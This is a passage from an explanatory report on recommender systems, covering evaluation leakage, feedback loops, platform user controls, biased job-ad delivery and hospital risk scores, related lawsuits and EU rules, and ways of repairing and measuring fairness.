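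News goes out of date much faster than music. Google Discover, a feed of articles and other items, uses one model to detect whether something newer has replaced an item and another to estimate how much interest in it has faded. Discover withholds the item if either model flags it. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that over two years this reduced users' complaints about stale content by 54.9%.

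### New users and new products

When a product first goes on sale, the log has no records of it, so collaborative filtering, which relies on who chose what, has no data for recommending it. As with products that rarely sell, a model can use content features instead, such as a lamp's price, material and photograph. This works only as well as those features describe the product. A new film has a director and a cast, but it doesn't yet have the reviews and viewers' tags that might best predict who will like it.

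The model can rely more on the new lamp's own sales as they come in. If similar lamps sell on 2% of exposures, the shop might treat the new lamp as though it had already sold twice in 100 exposures. After 100 real exposures and 5 sales, the estimate is 7 out of 200, or 3.5%. After 1,000 real exposures and 50 sales, it is 52 out of 1,100, or 4.7%, and the similar lamps hardly affect the estimate.

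But the lamp gets those exposures only if the shop shows it, and at 2% it would rank below an established lamp that sells at 3%. Deliberate exploration means showing an item more than its current estimate justifies in order to learn about it. One common method adds a margin for uncertainty to every estimate. If the margin is one standard error, the established lamp scores 3% + 0.1%. The new lamp, whose estimate rests on the equivalent of only 100 exposures, scores 2% + 1.4% and ranks first. If it then sells 18 times in 900 exposures, its estimate stays at 2%, its margin shrinks to 0.4%, and it drops below the established lamp. If it sells 45 times, it stays first. Purely random exposure would keep showing the lamp at the same rate in either case.

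New users are harder to describe in advance than new products. Some services ask them questions at sign-up. MovieLens, for example, asks people to rate a few films. Asking more questions improves the first recommendations, but more people quit before the end, and those who finish may be rating films they saw years ago. Services that ask nothing usually start by recommending popular items, which suit people with unusual tastes least.

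### Testing a model on the future

Builders usually test a model before launch on part of the log they kept out of training. If they choose that part at random, the model can learn from events that came after the ones it has to predict.

If a toy goes on sale in November and sells 1,000 times by the end of the year, a random 80/20 split of the year's log puts about 800 of those sales in the training data and 200 in the test data. The model learns that the toy is a bestseller and gets credit for recommending it to the 200 test buyers, including those who bought it on its first morning, when nobody could have known it would sell well. If the builders split the log at 31 October instead, all 1,000 sales fall in the test data, and the model fails to predict them, as it would have in the shop. A model retrained every day would have started recommending the toy within days, so builders who retrain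 daily should also move the split forward day by day.

Leave-one-out, another common method, tests the model on each person's last recorded action. The model trains only on that person's earlier actions, but it can still learn from what other people did later. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes how this happens. Suppose Anna's last action was in 2015, Ben was active before and after that, and Carla joined in 2018. The model learns that Anna resembles Ben and Ben resembles Carla, so it recommends Carla's favourites to Anna, though some did not exist in 2015.

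Ji and colleagues tested four models on data about films, local businesses, music and electronics, adding later years to the training data one at a time. All four models recommended items that weren't yet available at the time of the test. Compared with training that stopped at the end of the test year, the extra data changed accuracy by between −38% and +89.5%. The drops occurred partly because users couldn't have chosen items that weren't yet available. The models' accuracy ranking also changed, so a researcher could pick the wrong model.

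Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Split*, measured how much this matters for models that predict a person's next action. They trained many versions of three models on eight datasets and ranked them with several tests. Their most realistic test splits the log by date, then asks the model to predict each later action in turn, knowing everything the person did before it. The table compares the other tests with this one. The last column, which follows from the correlation if there are no ties, gives the share of pairs of versions that the two tests put in a different order:

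| Test | Rank correlation with the realistic test | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.71 | 14.5% |
| Split by date, predict each person's last action | 0.83 | 8.5% |
| Split by date, predict one later action at random | 0.91 | 4.5% |
| Split by date, predict all later actions at once | 0.43 | 28.5% |

So a split by date helps only if the test also measures the right thing. Leave-one-out did better when Gusak and colleagues compared only the best version of each model, ranking the models in close to the realistic order. It is still the usual choice, and they found it in 77.3% of 75 papers from 2022 to 2024. *SplitLight* (2026) found that in one shopping dataset, leaks of future data affected 89% of the actions to predict under leave-one-out.

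Splitting by date leaves fewer users to test on, between 10% and 44% of them in Gusak and colleagues' datasets. It also keeps the newest data out of training. On beauty product reviews, one model's score rose from 0.022 to 0.040 when they retrained it with the tuning period included. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) says that a single cut-off date for all users can produce a large distribution shift between training and test data, but describes it as the closest approximation to real use.

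Even a perfect split by date tests the new model on choices that people made from the old recommender's lists, which favours models that resemble the old one. Live tests don't fully remove this bias. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) points out that if a new model serves only a small test group, nearly all the data still come from people using the old one.

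### The feedback loop, round by round

Take two lamps that people like equally, so that 10% of those who see either one buy it. In the first round the shop shows each lamp to 500 people, and by chance lamp A sells 52 times and lamp B 48 times. The shop's simple model ranks the lamps by total recorded sales. From then on, the lamp in first place gets 800 views per round and the other gets 200:

| Round | Views of A | Views of B | Sales of A | Sales of B | A's share of all sales so far |
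|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 52 | 48 | 52% |
| 2 | 800 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 66% |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 71% |
| 4 | 800 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 73% |

After each round, the shop retrains its recommender, finds A further ahead and keeps it on top. A chance lead of four sales has grown to 184, although nobody's taste has changed.

Recording how often each product is shown reveals the error. By the end, A has sold 292 times in 2,900 views and B 108 times in 1,100, or about 10% for each. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) makes a related correction for an online shop, adjusting for the extra attention that products near the top of a list receive, and argues that this can spread visibility and sales more evenly.

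But dividing sales by views doesn't help if one lamp gets no views. Suppose A has a sales rate of 10.4% and B has 9.6% after the first round, and the shop then shows only the lamp with the higher rate. As A gets more views, its rate settles towards 10%, which is still above 9.6%, so the shop keeps showing A. B never gets the views that would correct its rate, however often the shop retrains.

### Simulations of sameness and minority tastes

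Researchers first studied the loop mostly by simulation, because few could experiment on a working service. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes who choose from ranked lists. They paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender and measured how much the two users' choices overlapped. They compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender given everyone's tastes.

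When the simulated recommender trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, and then the effect faded. When it retrained at every step, paired users' choices became more and more alike, without making the users better off. This happened with every method except random recommendation. The users who benefited least from their recommendations generally became most like their neighbours. Chaney and colleagues suggest that these may be people with minority tastes, whom a simple model describes poorly. In a preliminary trial, weighting the records reduced the sameness and made users better off.

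Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from the MovieLens ratings. In each of 20 rounds, three recommenders produced lists, the simulated users accepted some films, and the researchers added these to the data. They describe the effect on popularity with a formula. If the log holds *D* records and the recommender adds *K* more, whose items are more popular than the log's average by *θ*, the average rises by

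*Kθ* ÷ (*D* + *K*)

Suppose the films in 900 old records average 100 ratings each, and the films in 100 new records average 150. The overall average becomes 105. It rises further if the next recommended films are also more popular than the new average. The formula assumes that they are, so it explains how popularity bias can build up but doesn't prove that it will.

In the simulation, the recommended films became more popular round by round, and the range of films shrank. Women's recorded tastes moved further from their starting point than men's, and towards those of the whole original population, which was mostly male. Mansoury and colleagues stress that only the record of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. The result is also partly due to the simulated users, who accept a film according to its place in the list, whether or not they would like it, while real viewers can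 ignore a film at the top.

Such results can depend on small choices. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt Chaney and colleagues' simulation. They at first paired users by their true tastes instead of by the recommender's estimate of those tastes, a difference of one line of code. With this pairing, two of the recommenders made users less alike than the ideal recommender did. Both ways of pairing are reasonable, so the finding that recommenders make users more alike is less general than it seemed.

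Newer simulations also give conflicting results on individual variety. Using Amazon purchases, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* that the feedback loop made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated purchases overall on fewer products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) separates two comparisons that are easy to confuse, one between people who follow recommendations often and people who follow them rarely, and one between the same people earlier and later. Individual variety fell over time with every recommender and dataset in the study, and how often people followed recommendations mainly affected its starting level.

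### What happens on working services

A Netflix experiment on about 8.56 million people gives a more hopeful picture. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all Netflix employees at the time, compared subscribers whose recommender stayed the same with others who received every improvement the company made over 60 days in early 2025. The improvements raised total viewing and shifted both recommendations and viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. The most obscure titles gained very little.

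Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender suggests hits when it has too little data to find a better match. Better methods need fewer records per title, so they can match more people with moderately popular films. Obscure films still have too few records, and too few people would like them best. The experiment shows that a service can retrain constantly without concentrating viewing on hits. But both groups had a recommender, so the experiment doesn't show how Netflix's feedback loop affects viewing compared with having no such loop.

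*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment that showed the loop on a large short-video platform. The experiment tested a campaign of videos in which celebrities told people to go to bed. For a week, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase in use lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

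The researchers think this happened because the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. Since these people rarely saw such videos, there was little evidence that they liked them, as with lamp B. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender kept showing related videos after the boost stopped. If this is right, a week of different exposure was enough to close a gap that ordinary retraining had left in place, though that doesn't mean the change was good for people who were trying to sleep. A test that ended with the campaign would also have missed much of its effect.

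### When a person's life changes

People's own circumstances shift too, often without leaving a clear record. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of someone whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks the person reads and watches everything about it. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness. Considering only the past week would involve the same trade-off Instacart faced with flour. The recommender would soon drop the illness, but it would also stop taking into account that the person likes chess and hasn't had time for it lately.

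Telling the service directly should be quicker. On 13 October 2026 Meta announced Facebook controls that let people describe their interests and give feedback in their own words, which a language model interprets. Meta says recommendations can change within the same session, but also that it combines these instructions with its existing signals. Instagram's topic controls, called Your Algorithm, cover its main feed, Reels and the Explore page. Instagram also offers a reset, after which it starts learning from behaviour again. TikTok lets people adjust topics and filter keywords, though it says its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely.

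Trattner worries about what happens when a user's later behaviour contradicts their instruction. Someone who asks for no more videos about the illness may still pause on one, and a service that treats the request as one signal among many could gradually bring the subject back. A general reset doesn't solve this, because it discards the interests the person wanted to keep and lets the unwanted subject return.

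Researchers at Northwestern University tested complaints that TikTok keeps showing people videos they have rejected, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026). Shopifreaks' *TikTok’s ‘not interested’ feedback cuts unwanted videos 84% but only briefly* (2026) reports that, across 90 automated accounts shown videos about cooking, fitness and sports betting, pressing "not interested" reduced unwanted videos by about 84%, and skipping them by 48%. But the unwanted videos came back unless the account kept repeating the signal. Even a brief return to watching them undid the effect, so one lapse could bring betting videos back for someone trying to stop gambling.

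Trattner wants services to honour a request to pause or remove a topic for a stated time, unless the person changes it, and to explain what they will show instead. A softer "show me less" request could still adapt to behaviour. European law doesn't require this. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them, and the largest platforms must offer an option that doesn't use profiling. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further and recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, but they are voluntary. As Trattner acknowledges, better controls don't help people who never open the settings, so the defaults still have to be safe.

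## Unequal access to jobs and health care: documented cases

Badly chosen labels and uneven data have affected who hears about jobs and who gets extra medical care. These errors can do more harm than recommending an unwelcome video, because people can't apply for a job if they never see the vacancy. In most known cases, outsiders measured an unequal outcome but had to infer its cause because the companies didn't share their models or training data.

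### Medical costs as a proxy for need

American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex illnesses. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) explains that places are limited and that the scores used to choose patients often predict future medical spending as a proxy for need.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used risk score at a large academic hospital. The score used one year's insurance records, but not race, to predict a patient's costs in the next year. Patients in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration. The score didn't recommend products, but the label problem is the same as in a shop's recommender, because the score ranked people by a predicted label and the hospital acted on the ranking.

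At that cut-off, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

The study also traced this gap to spending, as Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If one group gets $2,000 of care per condition and another gets $1,600, people in the first group reach an $8,000 cut-off with four conditions and people in the second need five, even if the model predicts everyone's costs perfectly. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that the score predicted costs equally well for both races, so a test against its own label, cost, would have found nothing wrong.

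The reason for Black patients' lower costs is less certain. Obermeyer and colleagues point to unequal access to care, which could involve poverty, long journeys, inflexible jobs or distrust of doctors. The hospital's records don't show which of these causes are responsible, but cost is a poor label for need in any case.

Counting the patients who qualified would also have been misleading, because it could have suggested that Black patients had an advantage. They made up 12% of the people in the study and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, but they were also sicker on average. When the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health at the cut-off was gone, the Black share of those above it rose to 46.5%.

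The researchers also trained three models of their own on the same records, changing only the label:

| Label | Black patients among the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The number of conditions is a better label for need than cost is, but it still makes people who rarely see a doctor seem healthier than they are. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it.

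*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the finding comes from one score at one medical centre, but the score's manufacturer found the same pattern in national data on 3.7 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores by 84% by combining predictions of health and cost.

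*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that adding an input to a model can improve its predictions of a proxy while worsening its predictions of the real outcome. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives 40 miles from the hospital and so uses less care. If a model ranks patients by predicted cost, adding distance as an input will make its cost predictions more accurate but wrongly lower the distant patient's rank.

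### How predicted clicks affect who sees a job advertisement

Facebook's advertising system predicts how people will respond to an ad. When someone opens the site, the ads that could appear compete in an auction, for which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

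The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an employer bids $2 per click to advertise a warehouse job, and ignore the quality score:

| | Predicted chance of a click | Value of the job ad | Value of the best rival ad | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1.5% | 3.0 cents | 2.4 cents | job ad |
| Woman | 0.9% | 1.8 cents | 2.4 cents | rival ad |

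The model predicts that women are 60% as likely as men to click, which may be correct. But in this example every man sees the job ad and no woman does, so the log never records the interest of the nine women in every thousand who would have clicked.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) bought ads for 11 kinds of job to test whether real job ads reach uneven audiences. They used five pictures for each kind of job and kept the target audience, bidding strategy and running time the same for every ad. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% White for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. The ads ran at the same time and faced the same competition, so differences in who was online can't explain the gaps between their audiences.

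Facebook reported the sex of the people who saw an ad but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina voter records to choose only White voters from some regions and only Black voters from others. They then estimated race from the region where an ad appeared, although about 10% of deliveries fell outside the chosen regions.

Another experiment tested whether the skew came from people's reactions or from Facebook's predictions. The researchers took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the picture. When the ads targeted the whole country, men made up about 60% of the people shown the "male" pictures and about 45% of those shown the "female" ones, whether or not the pictures were visible. This is strong evidence that Facebook classified the pictures automatically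 and used the result to choose who saw the ads. The experiment could not show which past records had shaped those predictions, or how people who were not shown an ad would have responded to it.

Price can also skew an ad's audience. One ad's audience was more than 55% men on very low budgets and less than 45% men on high ones. Ali and colleagues attribute this to competition from other advertisers, which makes women more expensive to reach. They caution that other ads for the same kinds of job may reach different people than theirs did.

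### Jobs with the same requirements

More men than women may be qualified for lumber work, and US law lets employers take genuine job requirements into account. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, therefore compared vacancies with similar requirements at companies or in industries that employ different shares of women:

| Job | Fewer women | More women |
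|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 2% of drivers | Instacart: more than 50% of drivers |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all staff | Netflix: 35% of technical staff |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: 17.9% in car dealerships | Reeds Jewelers: 62% in jewellery shops |

If a platform considers only qualifications, both ads in a pair should reach about the same share of women. The researchers ran each pair with three audiences on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021. In all nine Facebook tests, the ad from the company or industry with more women reached a significantly larger share of women. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine tests showed no significant difference, and the ninth showed a small difference in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected.

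The LinkedIn tests could have missed a small skew. LinkedIn doesn't report the sex of the people who see an ad, so the researchers inferred it from the viewers' county. In the audience they describe in detail, LinkedIn withheld the county for roughly a third or more of the views. In one test with that audience, women accounted for 54% of the identifiable views of the Instacart ad and 49% for the Domino's ad. With only 900 identifiable views in total, a five-point gap could easily be chance, but the test could also easily miss a real gap of that size.

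Differences in qualifications do not easily explain the Facebook results, but differences in interest might, if women were more likely than men to click on an ad for Instacart. The researchers could not test this because they had no data on how people who did not see an ad would have responded. They argue that the legal exception for job requirements wouldn't cover such a preference, but take no position on whether Facebook or the advertiser would be liable.

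An advertiser's stated objective can change who sees a vacancy, as can the weights a job site gives to clicks and applications. The objective for these ads was to find Facebook users likely to take an action, such as applying. When Imana and colleagues chose to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps narrowed. But for each kind of job, at least two of the three tests still showed a significant skew, so an employer can't reliably avoid it by choosing a more neutral objective.

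### The American settlement and its results

In June 2022 the US Justice Department announced a lawsuit against Meta over housing ads and an agreement to settle it. Meta agreed to pay a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to those on a list they supplied. It also had to reduce the differences in race and sex between the people an advertiser targeted and those who saw the ad. The settlement did not cover job ads, but The Washington Times (2022) quotes a company blog post saying that Meta planned to use the same method for employment and credit ads.

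Meta's solution, the Variance Reduction System, compares each group's share of all recent ad views among the people an advertiser has targeted with its share of views of the ad itself. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men account for 45% of all recent views but 60% of the ad's views, and women for 55% and 40%, the variance is 15 percentage points. The system then changes the bids for some people. In the warehouse example, multiplying the bid for women by 1.5 raises the job ad's value to 2.7 cents, so it wins.

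The Justice Department later announced that the system had to keep the variance to at most 10 points for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and for 81% by estimated race. An outside reviewer would check whether Meta met these targets, and court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Meta's own paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports significant improvements in simulations and A/B tests.

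In their 2025 study, Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running ads for things like golf and hair products twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without that declaration. The variance by race was above 10 points in all 18 tests without the system and below 10 in all 18 with it. The variance by sex was below 5 points in 15 of 18 tests even without the system, so there was less to correct.

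The researchers did not know Meta's target shares, so they estimated them from the ads that Meta's system had adjusted. If those ads all reach similar audiences, they will look close to the target almost by definition. Still, it is a real change if ads for golf and for hair products reach similar audiences.

The system did much less when the researchers declared the hair-product ad as an employment or credit ad:

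| How the researchers declared the ad | Black share of views |
|---|---|
| No special category | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Estimated target | 42% |

These results suggest that Meta's voluntary version for jobs and credit was weaker than the one under court supervision. However, they come from one hair-product ad and three audiences, and results for real job ads might differ.

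Across all 36 tests, the system that made the shares fairer also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost per person by 12%. In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, fewer people in each group saw it.

The settlement's measure also has gaps. It counts views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as equal. It also gives large and small ads the same weight. The race target lets 19% of housing ads exceed the 10-point limit. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If views are distributed similarly among housing ads, Meta could meet the target while most views came from ads outside the limit. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta took advantage of this gap.

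### Two European decisions on job advertisements

Two national equality bodies in Europe examined Facebook's delivery of job ads in 2025. Both cases began with tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which had bought ads for several occupations without choosing an audience by sex. In February, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex because Facebook showed ads for typically female jobs mainly to women. In October, France's Defender of Rights found that the system treated men and women differently, which amounted to indirect discrimination. It asked Meta to report within three months on what it would do.

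Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A complainant therefore doesn't have to show that Meta meant to exclude women or that its model used their sex as an input. Neither body can issue a binding judgment, but their findings may help someone who goes to court.

Meta said it disagreed with the French decision and was considering its options. When Global Witness published its tests in 2023, the company replied that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender. That policy doesn't address the complaint about delivery, since Ali and colleagues found large gaps in who saw the ads even when the advertiser chose a neutral audience.

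### Amazon's abandoned résumé tool

Recruitment software can also affect people after they apply. In October 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool that rated applicants from one to five stars. A team had started building it in 2014, using résumés from the previous ten years, most of them from men.

According to five people familiar with the project, Amazon realised by 2015 that its recruiting tool did not treat men and women alike when rating candidates for technical jobs. It marked down résumés that included the word "women's", for example in the name of a chess club, as well as graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected how it handled these terms but couldn't be sure it would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people.

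The shortage of women's résumés doesn't fully explain the penalty, because a group's small size alone doesn't lead a model to score its members lower. Suppose the records contain 1,000 men and 100 women, and Amazon hired 10% of each. Those equal rates would not lead a model that predicts hiring to penalise the word "women's". The model might learn a penalty if Amazon had hired only 5% of the women, or if by chance it had hired few of the women with that word on their résumés. Reuters did not say what label the models learned to predict, so it is unclear whether Amazon's past hiring decisions were responsible.

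Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Reuters' sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon has not published the models or the data, and nobody has reported how large the penalty was. The case is good evidence that Amazon found a problem in its models, but it doesn't establish that any woman lost a job because of them.

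### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in the United States in 2023, and the case is still pending. He alleges that the software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

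A long run of rejections is weak evidence of bias by itself. If the decisions were independent, someone with a 1% chance at each of 100 jobs would have a 37% chance of getting none of them. With a 3% chance at each, that falls to 5%. To test for bias, researchers would need to know how the software treated similarly qualified people of different ages or races.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for people with age claims to join as a group, known as a collective. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in 2026 a federal judge also refused to dismiss the claims under California law.

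Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's response on 10 November 2026. More than 15,000 people had joined the age collective by then, and Workday asked the court to break it up, arguing that there was no evidence its AI had scored these people. It also opposed a request to let the plaintiffs represent much larger groups of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability, saying the groups could include millions of people.

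The lawsuit challenges three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the employer's requirements, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions. It also says that two companies built the features, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up. If so, the effects could vary between employers, and an average over all of Workday's customers might not reveal a serious problem at a few of them.

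No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that the hearing on the age collective is set for 9 March 2027. If Workday wins its motion at that hearing, the people who joined the collective would have to bring individual claims. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026.

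### The European rule on representative data

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements in advance for the data behind such systems if it classes them as high-risk. Under Article 10, training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must also suit the places where the system will operate and the people it will be used on.

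The article also requires developers to document where their data came from, how they labelled it and what they assume it measures. They must look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially where there is a feedback loop. Under strict conditions, the Act lets them use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias.

The hospital score shows why the rule about assumptions matters. If the hospital had added more Black patients to the data without changing the label, the model would still have predicted costs. But a developer who had to write down the assumption that cost measures medical need would at least have had a reason to check it. The Act sets no numerical limit on unequal results, so its effect depends largely on how thoroughly developers carry out these checks and how regulators judge them.

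Most recommenders fall outside the rule because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, doesn't include ordinary recommendations of products, music or videos. It does include systems intended for recruitment, such as those that place targeted job ads, filter applications or evaluate candidates, so a résumé-ranking tool like Amazon's would normally count. Meta asks advertisers to declare job ads and handles those ads differently, which would make it harder to argue that its ad system serves advertisers in general and so isn't intended for recruitment. The list also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care, so a score like the one in the hospital study could count if an authority used it that way.

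These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament adopted changes to the Act in June. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the requirements for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. The duties on data governance, risk management and human oversight stay the same. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028.

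Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and criticizes the 2026 changes for mostly postponing the requirements instead of fixing them. For job applicants, the delay means another 16 months in which developers don't have to meet the Act's data requirements, although existing anti-discrimination laws still apply. Many systems already in use may stay exempt for longer, because the Act generally covers older high-risk systems only after a significant change in their design.

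## Repairs compared: labels, data, training and the final list

A company that finds its recommender serving some people or suppliers badly can act at four points. It can change the label, correct or add to the data, build a fairness requirement into training, or rearrange the finished list before anyone sees it. Each repair suits a different fault:

| Where the team acts | Fault it can cure | Fault it leaves |
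|---|---|---|
| Label | The model predicts the wrong outcome, such as clicks instead of purchases that customers keep | Groups or products with few records |
| Data | Some groups or products have too few records, or misleading ones | A label that measures the wrong thing |
| Training | The model makes bigger errors for one group than it needs to with the data it has | A wrong label, and groups with no records |
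| Final list | Suitable products get too few places | Wrong predictions, and products that earlier steps dropped |

Changing the label can help a lot by itself. In the hospital study, replacing cost with the number of active conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top 3%. But the new label still missed illness in people who rarely see a doctor. Fixing that requires a repair to the data, such as weighting, random exposure or resampling. The same is true for people who ignore surveys, products that nobody sees and smaller groups.

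Reordering is the easiest repair to try, because it works with any model and needs no retraining. However, it takes the model's predictions as given. Suppose a clothing shop has room for two products and wants at least one of them to come from a small supplier:

| | Supplier | Purchases per 100 clicks | Kept purchases per 100 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeans | large | 10 | 5 |
| Coat | large | 9 | 4 |
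| Dress | small | 8 | 3 |
| Scarf | small | 6 | 5.5 |

A model that predicts purchases ranks the jeans and the coat highest. The reordering rule replaces the coat with the dress, which gives a small supplier a place but lowers the number of kept purchases. If the model had been trained on a label for kept purchases, the shop would have shown the scarf and the jeans and met its target for small suppliers without any rule.

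A fairness requirement in training has the same limit. It can make purchase predictions equally accurate for tall and short customers, but if the tall customers return twice as much, those predictions will still serve them worse. It therefore makes sense to choose the label first. Changing it later alters every prediction, so the team would have to remeasure the gaps between groups and redo any repair that depended on them.

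### Measuring fairness for users and suppliers

To tell whether a repair has worked, a team has to put a number on unfairness. Suppose a shop sells four lamps, W, X, Y and Z, each from a different supplier, and shows two lamps to each of four people:

| | Lamps shown | Lamps liked | Share liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | W, X | W, X | 100% |
| Bea | W, Y | none | 0% |
| Carl | W, X | W | 50% |
| Dan | W, Y | Y | 50% |

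A common measure of user-side fairness is the gap between groups in average recommendation quality. The women and the men each liked half of what they saw on average, so the gap is zero.

For supplier-side fairness, many researchers use the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe unequal incomes. It can be written as

Gini = average difference between two items' exposures ÷ (2 × average exposure)

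The shop showed lamp W four times, X and Y twice each, and Z never. The six possible pairs of lamps differ by 2, 2, 4, 0, 2 and 2 exposures, an average of 2, and the average exposure per lamp is also 2. The Gini coefficient is the average difference divided by twice the average exposure, so it is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. Equality of exposure is one minus the Gini coefficient, also 0.5, where 1 means that every lamp gets the same exposure. Neither figure measures what people want. There was no reason to show lamp Z if nobody would have liked it, but if Bea would have loved it, the recommender failed both her and the supplier.

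The zero gap between women and men also hides that Bea liked nothing she saw. Applying the same formula to the four people's shares instead of the lamps' exposures gives a Gini coefficient of 0.5. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) gives a real example with groups of 11 and 901 users. Their average nDCG scores were 0.546 and 0.471. The Gini coefficient was only 0.037 between the groups, but 0.446 across the 912 individuals. Rampisela picked these two groups by hand, but found the same tendency with eight recommenders and three datasets, however the users were grouped.

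Rampisela also found flaws in many of the measures. Some can't reach their best score. If the shop had 100 lamps and still only eight places to fill, the fairest option would be to show eight lamps once each, but equality of exposure would be only 0.07. Other measures fail in particular cases, for instance because the formula divides by zero. Some give scores in such a small part of their scale that everything looks fair. For the same set of systems, one measure gave scores from 0 to 0.04 and another gave scores from 0.6 to 1, although both run from 0 (fair) to 1 (unfair). Rampisela rescaled several measures so that 0 and 1 stand for the fairest and unfairest possible lists. Without this correction, a score is more useful for comparing two systems than for judging one.

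*The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations* (Krause, Göritz and Gratz, 2025) describes another flaw, in a measure that compares the average scores a model gives each item for women and for men. Dividing every score by ten cuts the measured gap to a tenth, but everyone still gets the same list. The paper therefore also compares the items' ranks.

### Replacing ratings with percentiles

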